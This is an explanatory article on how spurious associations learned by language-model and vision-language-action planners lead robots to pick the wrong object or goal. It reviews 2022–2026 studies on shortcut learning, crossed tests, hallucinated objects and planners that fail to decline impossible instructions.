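# Spurious associations in language-model planners and their effect on robotic manipulation

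## Language-model planners on robots, and what makes an association spurious

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Since about 2022, roboticists have used such models to work out what a robot should do in response to requests in ordinary language. Many of the models now take images as well as text and answer in text, labels or image coordinates. These are called vision-language models, or VLMs. A language-model planner is a model of either kind that turns an instruction, together with a description or image of the scene, into steps for a robot. Its training gives it household knowledge that nobody has to program in, such as where milk goes. It also picks up regularities from its training data that do not hold where the robot is working, and the robot may then fetch the wrong object, look for one that is not there, or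 repeat a familiar action against its instruction.

Two bottles, alike in size and shape, stand on a kitchen counter. One holds a blue glass cleaner and the other a blue sports drink, and only the labels tell them apart. Someone tells a robot, "Put the cleaning fluid away." The robot should put the cleaner in the cupboard under the sink and leave the drink where it is.

A robot arm's motors need a stream of target positions or forces, but a language model slowly produces text. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated and real robots at the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, whereas the models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4. An arm bolted to a table can tolerate slower commands because it cannot fall over, but something still has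 to turn the model's output into motion. This component, called the executor, may be a fixed skill, a motion planner or a learned policy (a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next). Systems differ mainly in where the model's output stops and the executor's work begins.

### Four ways from a sentence to a movement

In the oldest arrangement, the model writes a plan of named steps, such as "find the cleaning fluid" and "pick it up", and each step calls a skill the robot already has. Two papers from 2022 made the idea popular. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Wenlong Huang and colleagues showed that a large language model could break a request like "make breakfast" into sensible steps without further training. Many of those steps matched nothing the simulated household could execute, so they replaced each one with the most similar permitted action. SayCan, from Google,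 ran on a real robot with a fixed list of skills. For each skill, it multiplied the language model's probability for that skill as the next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would work from where the robot was. The robot ran the skill with the highest product. The language model's probability came from text alone, so a strong association in the text could favour a step regardless of what was on the counter.

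Planners have since become much less tied to a fixed list of skills. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google planner that lets developers declare whatever the robot can do as tools, such as navigation commands or a learned movement model. The planner calls these tools in turn and uses the video feed to judge when each step is done. In one demonstration, it had Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetch a popcorn snack on request. When the executor is a model that understands sentences, the steps need not come from a list. The planner that Google DeepMind (2025) released a year earlier already passed on a plain-language instruction for each step.

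A second option is to have the model write a program. Code as Policies, another 2022 system, established this approach, in which the model writes code that calls functions for perception and movement, and the robot runs the code. For the two bottles, the program might send the words "cleaning fluid" to an object detector and move the gripper to the box with the highest score. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) points out that at run time the code, not the model, determines what happens next, and it handles only the cases it checks. If the detector returns both bottles with nearly equal scores, the gripper goes to the higher-scoring one unless the model included code for near ties. *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark of this approach across 12 models, found that success rates rise when people supply well-made high-level functions and fall as those functions are removed, so part of the model's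 apparent skill comes from the people who wrote the functions.

A model with vision can also mark places on the camera image instead of describing them in words. Asked for the cleaning fluid, it returns a pixel on one of the two bottles, or a series of waypoints that lead to the bottle and then to the cupboard. According to the trade publication The Decoder, Google's ER 1.6 planner beat earlier models at pointing at objects, among other abilities. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma et al., 2026) compares several waypoint designs. In one, the VLM draws a flat path on the image and a separate policy follows it. Others add depth to each point, or place the points in three dimensions. In the paper's own system, each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm's joints, whether the gripper is open or closed, and the number of small movements to get there.

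A pixel does not identify the object it marks, so if it lands on the wrong bottle, an executor that receives only the path will carry the drink to the cupboard as smoothly as it would have carried the cleaner. The executor that Xie and colleagues use also receives the images and the instruction, so it can depart from the waypoints, which may correct an error or introduce one.

The last arrangement removes the separate plan. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movement itself. Most VLAs are built from a VLM. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which the VLM processes the images and the instruction, and then either the same network outputs the movement or a second network, the action expert, computes it from the VLM's internal representations. VLAs learn from demonstrations,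 which are recordings of a robot performing the task, often with a person steering it. According to *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), such policies don't require the builder to define a vocabulary of skills, but they need many demonstrations. In the kitchen, a VLA given the instruction "put the cleaning fluid away" starts moving the arm, and unless the system also produces some text, nobody can tell which bottle the arm is heading for until it gets there.

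### What is in use in late 2026

Commercial systems mostly combine a planner with a VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page describes a system with a VLA for motor control and an "embodied reasoning" model for multi-step plans. Parada (2026) announced the current version of the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on November 10, 2026. The VLA can carry out fairly involved requests without help. For the July version, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of a humanoid that responds to a single sentence by walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it into a green bin on the bottom shelf. Car production lines now use the planner and VLA together. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that humanoids at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany pick loose parts out of bulk containers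 and lay them in trays in the order each car needs. The reasoning model follows the workflow, the VLA moves the arms and hands, and the success rate was 96%.

Physical Intelligence makes VLAs for other firms' robots and has released a series of them, from π0 in October 2024 to π0.7 in April 2026. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) introduced a service that lets customers upload their own demonstrations, adapt a model to them and run it on their machines. One partner has an autonomous wheel loader filling dump trucks in Utah. Customers' own recordings shape what their robots learn, and a customer may well record at only one site with the cameras in one place.

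General-purpose models with no robotics training can now control robots too, though less reliably. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let eight coding agents choose whether to solve simulated tasks by issuing movements directly, writing a program, or training a policy. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6% of 456 hard tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, by default, no second try. With full access to the simulator's state and unlimited resets, it solved 77.5% of the 391 tasks that allowed this. Resets helped it more than exact knowledge of the objects did, which suggests that many of its failures came from handling objects rather than confusing them with one another.

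A language model's performance on a robot depends heavily on the interface. In the Anthropic tests, from July, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it commanded a simulated arm move by move. The models did far better when they supervised a VLA, but the supervised VLA still did worse than the same VLA alone, except on tasks that the VLA could not do, where the strongest models helped. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, got better results with an interface between these two. Their VLM proposes small measured motions, such as a move forward by 12.20 millimetres, and a conventional controller carries them out. This system solved 66.7% of a set of simulated tabletop tasks with a small, fast model and 83.3% with GPT-6 Sol. They list choosing the wrong object or target location among the main causes of the remaining failures.

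### Priors, spurious associations and shortcuts

Choosing the right object requires grounding, which means tying a word in the instruction or plan to the actual object or place in the scene, such as "cleaning fluid" to one of the two bottles. Grounding can fail for ordinary reasons, such as glare on the label or a hand in front of the camera. It can also fail because of what the model learned before it received any picture of this kitchen.

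A model gives some answers more weight than others before any evidence from the scene comes in, and that initial weighting is its prior. A bottle of blue liquid on a kitchen counter is, in most of the writing and most of the photographs people produce, something to drink, and drinks go in the fridge. If the label faces the wall, this prior gives the robot a reasonable first guess. The trouble starts when the label faces the camera, reads "glass cleaner", and the bottle goes into the fridge all the same. (A planner may even write a step for an object that is not in the room, a hallucinated object.)

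A spurious association is a link between a cue and an answer that held in the training data even though the cue does not make the answer correct. For example, bottles next to drinking glasses might nearly always hold drinks in the training pictures. But being next to a glass does not make a liquid drinkable, and someone who has just polished the glasses may leave the cleaner beside them.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious association instead of the evidence the task calls for. For example, a planner might assume that the bottle by the glasses is the drink and the other is the cleaning fluid, without using the labels. This rule may work for months in a tidy kitchen. A prior that favours a drink is harmless as long as a legible label can outweigh it. Once the model's answer stops depending on the label, nobody will notice the problem until the bottles change places and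 the robot puts glass cleaner where drinks go.

### Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut

Gerigk and colleagues give a formal definition for VLAs that applies to the kitchen example with little change. Suppose a technician records demonstrations over two days, with both bottles on the counter throughout. On Monday a checked cloth covers the counter, and every recording shows the drink going into the fridge. On Tuesday the counter is bare, and every recording shows the cleaner going into the cupboard.

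Let $T$ be the task that the instruction names and $A$ the desired action. Let $U$ be the visual information the task needs: where the bottles stand, what their labels say, where the doors are. Let $Z$ be a visual cue with no bearing on the task, here the cloth. The camera image contains both, $X = (U, Z)$. In the recordings the task and the cue depend on each other, which Gerigk and colleagues write as

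$$I_{\text{train}}(T; Z) > 0.$$

$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two tasks are equally common and the cloth appears in every recording of one and none of the other, $I$ is one bit, because the presence or absence of the cloth is enough to identify the task. If the technician had recorded each task half the time with the cloth and half without, $I$ would be zero.

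The intended policy is $\pi_{\text{intended}}(A \mid U, T)$. It picks its action from the relevant visual information and the instruction. The shortcut policy is $\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A \mid U, Z)$, in which the cloth takes the place of the instruction. Write $z(T)$ for the state of the counter that went with task $T$ in training. Every recording then has $Z = z(T)$, so on every recording the two policies can produce the same action:

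$$\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A \mid U, z(T)) = \pi_{\text{intended}}(A \mid U, T).$$

Training pushes a policy to match the demonstrator's movements. When each task is always recorded with its own cloth, a policy that looks only at the cloth matches them as well as one that uses the instruction, so the training error gives no reason to prefer the second. Which one the policy learns then depends on which is easier to learn. Gerigk and colleagues describe shortcut learning as the use of a predictive correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and a cloth that covers half the picture is easy to learn. The pairing need not be perfect. If the cloth is wrong in 5 of every 100 recordings, the mutual information between cloth and task is still about 0.7 bits, and a policy that looks only at the cloth picks the right task 95 times.

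There are two instructions and two counters, so four combinations, and the technician recorded only two of them.

| | Checked cloth on the counter | Bare counter |
|---|---|---|
| **"Put the drink away"** | Recorded in training. Intended policy: drink to fridge. Shortcut policy: drink to fridge. | Never recorded. Intended policy: drink to fridge. Shortcut policy: **cleaner to cupboard**. |
| **"Put the cleaning fluid away"** | Never recorded. Intended policy: cleaner to cupboard. Shortcut policy: **drink to fridge**. | Recorded in training. Intended policy: cleaner to cupboard. Shortcut policy: cleaner to cupboard. |

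Testing on the recorded combinations cannot distinguish the two policies, however many trials are run. Moving the bottles does not help, because the shortcut policy also uses $U$ and will find them. Rewording the instruction is misleading, because a policy that ignores the instruction will appear robust to paraphrase. Putting a third cloth on the counter might make the shortcut policy fail, but the failure would not show what the policy had relied on. Distinguishing the policies requires a crossed test, which uses the unrecorded cells, where the cue of one training task is paired with the instruction of the other. In one of Gerigk and colleagues' simulated set-ups, π0 succeeded in 70% of trials on the trained pairings and attempted the cue's task in 99% of crossed trials.

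They score crossed trials for both success and the shortcut rate, the share of trials in which the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue. They measure the shortcut rate separately because a robot can fail a crossed trial without following the cue, for instance by knocking the bottle over. More demonstrations fix the problem only if they include the missing combinations. Ten thousand more recordings on Monday's cloth and Tuesday's bare counter would leave the two policies just as hard to tell apart.

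The cues a language-model planner relies on are rarely as irrelevant as a tablecloth. A bottle's location is weak but real evidence of its contents, and a planner that ignored it would do worse whenever the label is hidden. The crossed test still works if the decisive evidence is visible. The tester puts the cleaning fluid by the glasses and the drink by the sink, with both labels facing the camera, and asks for each in turn. If the planner sends the robot to the drink when the instruction names the cleaning fluid, it has given location more weight than the label. With either kind of cue, the tester has to think of it first, and a test that swaps tablecloths will not detect a policy that relies on light from the window.

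## Where the language model's associations come from

A tester trying to guess which cue a planner relies on can start with how developers build its language model. They pretrain it on a very large amount of text, then post-train it on examples or ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. Often they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust it based on a score for each attempt. Whoever puts the model on a robot then writes a prompt. A misleading association can get in at any of these stages. Nearly all the experiments that trace how this happens used text questions and no robot, so they don't show how often a robot would act on the association.

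### Pretraining: words that appear together

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Words that often appear near each other help predict each other, so the model learns to associate them whether or not the link means anything. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of the open model OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. How often two things appear together seems to matter more than how often either one appears. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) scored how regularly OLMo models encode facts such as a country's currency. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms in a fact co-occur, compared with 0.66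 and 0.59 for the frequency of each term.

Those correlations come from text that nobody controlled, whereas Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, set the exposure themselves. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in a fifth. They then trained three existing models further on text about these people and varied the dose, meaning how heavily the text tied one of the shared facts to one member of the pair. Since the fact is true of both, mentioning it should favour neither. At a dose of zero the preference was small, between 0.002 and 0.028. At full dose it rose to 0.064 in Llama-3.2, 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and 0.564 in Ministral-3. The scores are differences in log-probability per token, so 0.564 multiplies the odds between the two people by about 1.8, and 0.064 by only 1.07. The researchers retrained just the last four blocks of finished models,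 so the size of the effect in a full pretraining run could be quite different. The direction of the effect matters more for the two bottles, because "blue" describes both liquids and can still pull a planner towards the drink if blue liquids in the training text are mostly drinks.

Language models can learn spurious associations from data that contains no false statements. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people and controlled the probability that a surname determined an attribute such as birth city. Every biography was accurate. As the surname became more predictive, models trained on the biographies recalled fewer true facts about the people in them and refused to answer less often when asked about people they had never encountered. The models ranged from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones did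 no better.

The same team then tested finished models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was high, the models gave higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more often across ten runs. Some of that confidence is probably justified, because things that appear together often do belong together. But where overlap was highest, most methods for detecting wrong answers did barely better than chance on the two open models tested this way. A robot builder who trusts a planner because it gives the same answer every time may therefore still get the wrong bottle.

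Language models make the same kind of error in everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many answer "walk", because short distances go with walking, although the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built 500 questions of this kind, in which a familiar word association points to one option and a constraint stated in the question rules it out. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. In a companion test, the models had to tell similar scientists apart, and they made many errors even when they knew the relevant facts and could answer questions about them correctly one at a time. Hu and colleagues did not count how often the associated words appear together in the models' training text, so the link between these errors and pretraining is an inference.

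A strong association doesn't produce an error by itself. When Tong and colleagues neutralised a single keyword in a question, the model's preference between the two answers moved by an average of 0.45 where it had been wrong and 0.50 where it had been right. The two groups differed more in how often keywords shifted the preference in opposite directions, which happened in 19.3% of keyword pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for right ones. Models also learn more than co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports on small models trained on speech to children, together with descriptions of the surroundings. Early in training, co-occurrence counts partly explained how well a model tied words to the surroundings. Later gains in Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, diverged from those counts.

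### Sentence form

Language models can learn to use a request's grammatical pattern as a cue, as well as its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For instance, every statement linking a place to its country followed the same sequence of parts of speech. The wording stayed vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that only the pattern indicated the subject. The researchers then tested the models on facts written in their own pattern and in the pattern of another subject.

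The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their own sentence pattern and 40% in a borrowed one. The two smaller models fell from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%. The largest model still got 84% right when the researchers rewrote the sentence in a new form, so unfamiliar wording alone does not explain its drop. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern left accuracy at 90% to 93%, which shows that the pattern mattered more than the meaning. But accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% with random words of the right grammatical type. The paper's example of a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of its controlled test.

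The evidence for commercial models is weaker. On a task of labelling the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% when the sentence pattern changed, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 100% to 44%. Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that either model had trained on these patterns. They also classed a pattern as familiar for a given question if the model answered correctly in it, and as foreign if it didn't, which would produce some gap whatever the cause. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, or planners given household requests. If most sentences of the form "put the ... away" in a planner's training were about food, asking it to put away the bottle of cleaner would be a reasonable test for the effect.

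### Post-training: features that go with good answers

Post-training data can also contain accidental correlations, for example if the people who wrote the good answers tended to include dates. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added correlations of this kind to nine datasets, in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained Llama models of three sizes on them using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers, while DPO and KTO also use bad answers and teach it to favour the good ones. The researchers tested the resulting 162 models on broader data without the added correlations. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first with 10% and then with 90% of the training examples affected.

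| What the good answers had in common | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Questions about a text: contained a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Arithmetic: result always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |

Training on answers that were nearly all "no answer" severely hurt the supervised models' performance. The date had almost no effect, and the restricted range of results was associated with better arithmetic after supervised training. So a surface feature in the data need not become a shortcut, though accuracy can miss one that does. A model that had learned to add needless dates to otherwise correct answers would score the same as one that had not, and Shuieh and colleagues did not report how often the models added them. The study also did not include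 models trained on clean data for comparison.

### Reinforcement learning: a cue tied to a tool

Some robot planners, including Google's, call the robot's abilities as tools. Models often learn when to call a tool through reinforcement learning, which usually rewards only the final result and leaves the tool calls themselves unsupervised. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 factual questions that benefit from web search and 500 mathematics problems that benefit from running code. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. They then added the cue to mathematics problems and compared how often the model searched the web with and without it.

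On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the web-index line raised the rate of needless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, because the model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. Anyone checking only the answers would have missed the extra searches. A robot cannot disregard a needless action as easily, because an action such as opening a fridge has already changed its surroundings.

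Cues seemed to cause much needless tool use only when they suited the tool and the model had learned the task. When the researchers attached cues that looked like code to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, but its mathematics hardly improved, and cues attached to the mathematics problems produced little needless use of the code tool. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that a model becomes more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool.

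They also weakened the link between cue and tool, this time using an instruction about how to format the answer as the cue. When all the training questions with the cue were search questions, needless searches on the harder mathematics set rose by 21.7 points. The rise was 12.1 points at 90%, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. This sharp cut-off may not be reliable, because each figure comes from one training run of one small model. A penalty of half a point for every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary cut needless searches to nearly zero, and accuracy held up.

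### A few examples in the prompt

A prompt can create an association without any change to the model. Builders often show a planner a few worked examples, which may share something by accident. The classic demonstration is Hindsight Neglect, a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes its prompt, which contains ten bets, each with its odds, its outcome and a correct verdict on whether taking it was the right decision. In all ten, good bets won and bad bets lost. In the last question, someone with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5 takes the bet and wins. The right verdict is no, because the bet loses 46.70 dollars on average, but following the pattern leads to yes.

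The organisers tested models of different sizes. Small models answered at about chance, presumably because they could neither work out the bet nor spot the pattern. From roughly 10²² training operations, most model families fell below chance, which means they had started to follow the outcome. GPT-4 did well, so the strongest models no longer make this particular mistake, but the same mechanism still applies to planners. If every example plan in a prompt is correct and happens to end at the fridge, the prompt doesn't distinguish "put things where they belong" from "put things in the fridge".

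### The same associations make planners useful

Most of the associations a planner has learned about kitchens are correct. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, used such associations to help a robot find things it could not see. Their system, CoCo-TAMP, asks GPT-4o a multiple-choice question, for example whether a toaster is most likely in the kitchen, bathroom, living room or garage. It turns the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters into a starting belief about the toaster's location. It also uses similarity between objects, so finding a banana raises the estimated chance that an apple is nearby. The planner then prefers to look where the belief is highest.

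In simulated homes, the full system cut planning and execution time by an average of 62.7% compared with a baseline that started with every location equally likely and ignored similarity. The language model's first guess alone produced much of this gain. In homes with six rooms and twelve surfaces, the baseline took 1,205 seconds longer than the full system and replanned 17.2 more times. Adding only the first guess reduced those gaps to 248 seconds and 2.9 replans. On a real robot that moved an apple between two rooms, the time fell from 365 seconds to 100, but similarity alone brought it down to 112.

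The simulated homes came from a dataset that places objects where people would expect them, so the language model's guesses were bound to be good. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested homes with the objects scattered at random. The versions of the planner that updated their beliefs using the rules of probability still finished every task. A version in which the language model revised the belief after each look failed in three of five homes because it exceeded the limit of 100 replans. Five homes is a small sample, but both kinds of planner used the same language model and differed in how they updated its guess after the robot looked.

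If the robot can see a share $v$ of a room, the system puts the chance of missing an object that is there at $(1-v) + 0.01v$, where 0.01 is the detector's assumed miss rate. Suppose the language model assigns a 95% probability to the object being in the kitchen. If the robot sees nine tenths of the kitchen without finding the object, that probability drops to 68% and the other rooms gain the difference. This update does not use the language model again. When the robot comes across some other object, the system computes the similarity scores from a language model's numerical representations of what the objects are used for. It also asks GPT-4o whether to apply the scores, since finding one light switch does not mean that the others are in the same room.

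In *LLM-GROP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a language model supplies the common sense a robot needs to set a table. When a wheeled robot with one arm is asked to set out certain items, the model, GPT-3 in the main experiments, provides their usual arrangement and the distances between them. A logic program rejects contradictory arrangements, such as one that puts the fruit bowl both below and to the right of the fork, and a geometric check rejects positions where items overlap or hang over the edge. The robot completed 38 of 45 real trials (84.4%). Three of the failures came from navigation and four from handling objects. Student raters gave the real tables between 3.06 and 3.93 out of 5, and in simulation they preferred the system's tables to those of every comparison method, two of which placed the items at random.

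In table setting, the language model's association is nearly the same as the correct answer, since a fork belongs on the left by convention. The robot also identified the objects by QR codes, so the language model never had to decide which item was the fork. The checks would not catch a wrong convention, such as a layout that suits a different country, but they do keep the robot from using a layout that doesn't fit the table.

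### When an observation can overrule the guess

A guess about the scene is safe to use if looking can change it, and how much looking is enough depends on how strong the guess was. Take the bottle of glass cleaner again, with its label facing the camera. Suppose the planner's prior, from text and photographs, is that a bottle of blue liquid on a counter holds a drink with probability 0.98 and a cleaner with probability 0.02. Suppose also that the label reader reports "cleaner" for 90% of cleaners and, by mistake, for 5% of drinks. These numbers are made up. The reader reports "cleaner", and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

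$$\frac{P(\text{cleaner} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{drink} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 0.37.$$

The first report raises the probability of a cleaner from 2% to 27%, but the robot still puts the bottle in the fridge. A second report, taken from a new angle so that its errors are independent of the first report's, multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 87%. If the prior for a drink had been 0.9999, the robot would have needed four such reports to get past 50%. Running the reader four times on the same photograph would not provide four independent reports, because it would probably make the same mistake each time.

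The arithmetic is correct, but the prior is wrong for this kitchen. A prior of 98% might be about right across all counters, but this one has two blue bottles, one of which holds cleaner, so the prior should be 50%. A single report would then make it 95% likely that the bottle holds cleaner. If a planner stated its prior as a number, someone could at least correct it.

A planner that writes out its next step has no such number to correct, and it may not weigh the label at all. Hu and colleagues' mathematical account of these errors assumes the extreme case, in which the odds between the two candidate answers depend only on training frequency and the rest of the prompt does not change them. In the formula, a planner that ignores the label multiplies the odds by 1, so a hundred clear views of the words "glass cleaner" would leave it at 49 to 1 for the drink. Hu and colleagues expect models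 to do better when the two cues have often appeared together in training, because the model can then learn which one matters in context. McKenzie and colleagues found something close to the extreme case in another winning task, where the prompt told the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones more often corrected it.

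## How associations put the wrong object or goal into a written plan

In some robot systems, the language model first describes how the room should look once the task is finished. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines this step formally. The model receives the request and a scene list, which names each object in the room and gives its current and possible states. It then writes goals in a logical notation. A node goal assigns a state to one object, such as (sink cupboard, closed). An edge goal puts two objects in a relation, such as (glass cleaner, inside, sink cupboard). Other software then works out the actions and the arm's path.

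The software that works from the written goal never receives the original request. Suppose someone asks the robot to put the cleaning fluid away and the language model writes (glass cleaner, inside, fridge). The robot opens the fridge, puts the cleaner on a shelf and reports success. The goal can also contain a hallucinated object, or give a real object a state it cannot have. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a request to arrange some chairs produced the goal (chair, arranged), although the list of allowed states for a chair included only clean, free, grabbed and occupied.

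### Planners from 2026 and missing objects

Planners from 2026 still write plans that rely on things that are not there. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets. The right response was always to decline or ask a question. Some instructions named an object missing from the picture, such as a rubber duck. Others could refer to several objects, or described a change that had already been made, such as turning off a monitor that was off. Another language model sorted the answers into plans and refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model declined or questioned.

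| Model | Object missing (1,250 instructions) | Several objects match (420) | Already done (957) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7 | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

ER 1.6, the only model of the six built for robots, wrote a plan for more than two thirds of the missing objects. Yeke and colleagues grouped GPT-5.4's wrong answers by type. In the largest group (964 answers), the model picked one of several matching objects without asking. In another 430, it made up a specific target that the picture did not show, and in 287 it proposed a search and then assumed that the search would succeed.

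The missing objects were chosen to be unlikely in the scene, such as a rubber duck on a workbench, so expectations about the room can't explain these plans. The assumption that the object is present more likely comes from the request itself, because people who write "give me the duck" usually have a duck. A missing kettle in a kitchen might well be harder, since both the request and the room suggest a kettle, but the benchmark focuses on surprising objects.

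GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with more reasoning: it declined 12.7% of the missing-object instructions with reasoning turned off, but only 4.6% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model construct a workaround.

The standard prompt told the model to respond with what it would do to complete the task, which did little to suggest that it could refuse. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding an explicit policy on when to decline, with some examples, raised ER 1.6's score from 18.2% to 93.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.6%. So these models can often recognise a bad request if the prompt makes declining an option. But a planner that refused everything would score 100%, because every instruction in the set is one to decline, so these gains don't show how often the new prompt would make a planner refuse ordinary tasks. Google and OpenAI have since released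 newer models, which may do better under the standard prompt.

### Making the scene and the task disagree

With photographs, it is hard to know whether a planner invented the duck or mistook something else for it. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the models the scene as text. They took household tasks from an existing benchmark, which uses two simulators called VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and altered the prompts in four ways. This gave 2,574 prompts, which they put to 12 models:

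- They mentioned absent objects in the request without changing the task. "Find the basket of clothes" became "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave".
- They deleted something the task needed from the scene list, such as the washing machine.
- They replaced the names in the list with synonyms, so that the robot had a "washer" and "detergent" while the request still mentioned a washing machine and soap.
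- They swapped the whole list for one from an unrelated scene. A robot asked to put soap in the washing machine might have only a table and a plate.

The extra objects and the synonyms leave the task possible, so the correct goal stays the same. When a needed object is missing or the whole list is wrong, the correct answer is an empty goal, which keeps the robot still but doesn't explain why. *TRUST-NAV*, a benchmark in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), requires the planner to reject the instruction and also report the inconsistency in its 40 instructions of this kind.

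Chakraborty and colleagues used two measures of hallucinated objects, both borrowed from work on image captions. CHAIR is the share of the objects in the output that are not in the scene:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{absent objects named in the output}}{\text{all objects named in the output}}.$$

POPE starts from the absent objects instead. For each one, the researchers check whether the output mentions it:

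$$P_O = \frac{\text{absent objects that the output mentions}}{\text{absent objects checked}}.$$

Suppose the request is to wash a jacket and some trousers with soap, and the list contains neither soap nor a washing machine. The model writes (jacket, inside, washing machine), (trousers, inside, washing machine) and (washing machine, on). One of the three objects it names is absent from the list, so $C_O = 1/3$, or 33%. It mentions one of the two absent objects, the machine but not the soap, so $P_O = 1/2$, or 50%. If it had also written that the basket should be empty and the door closed, it would have named five objects, and $C_O$ would have dropped to 20% while $P_O$ stayed at 50%. The study reports both measures because length affects $C_O$ in this way.

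The table shows $C_O$ in percent for VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators.

| Model | Unaltered prompt | Extra objects in request | Needed object deleted | Synonyms in list | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
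| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

An unrelated scene caused the most hallucination in nearly every model. GPT-4o's share of hallucinated objects rose from 1.0% to 36.8%, and its goals mentioned 60.9% of the absent objects checked. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Its share rose from 0 to 6.0%, and its goals mentioned 20.1% of the absent objects. Larger models mostly ignored a stray microwave in the request, but larger Llama models hallucinated almost as much as smaller ones when the whole scene was wrong.

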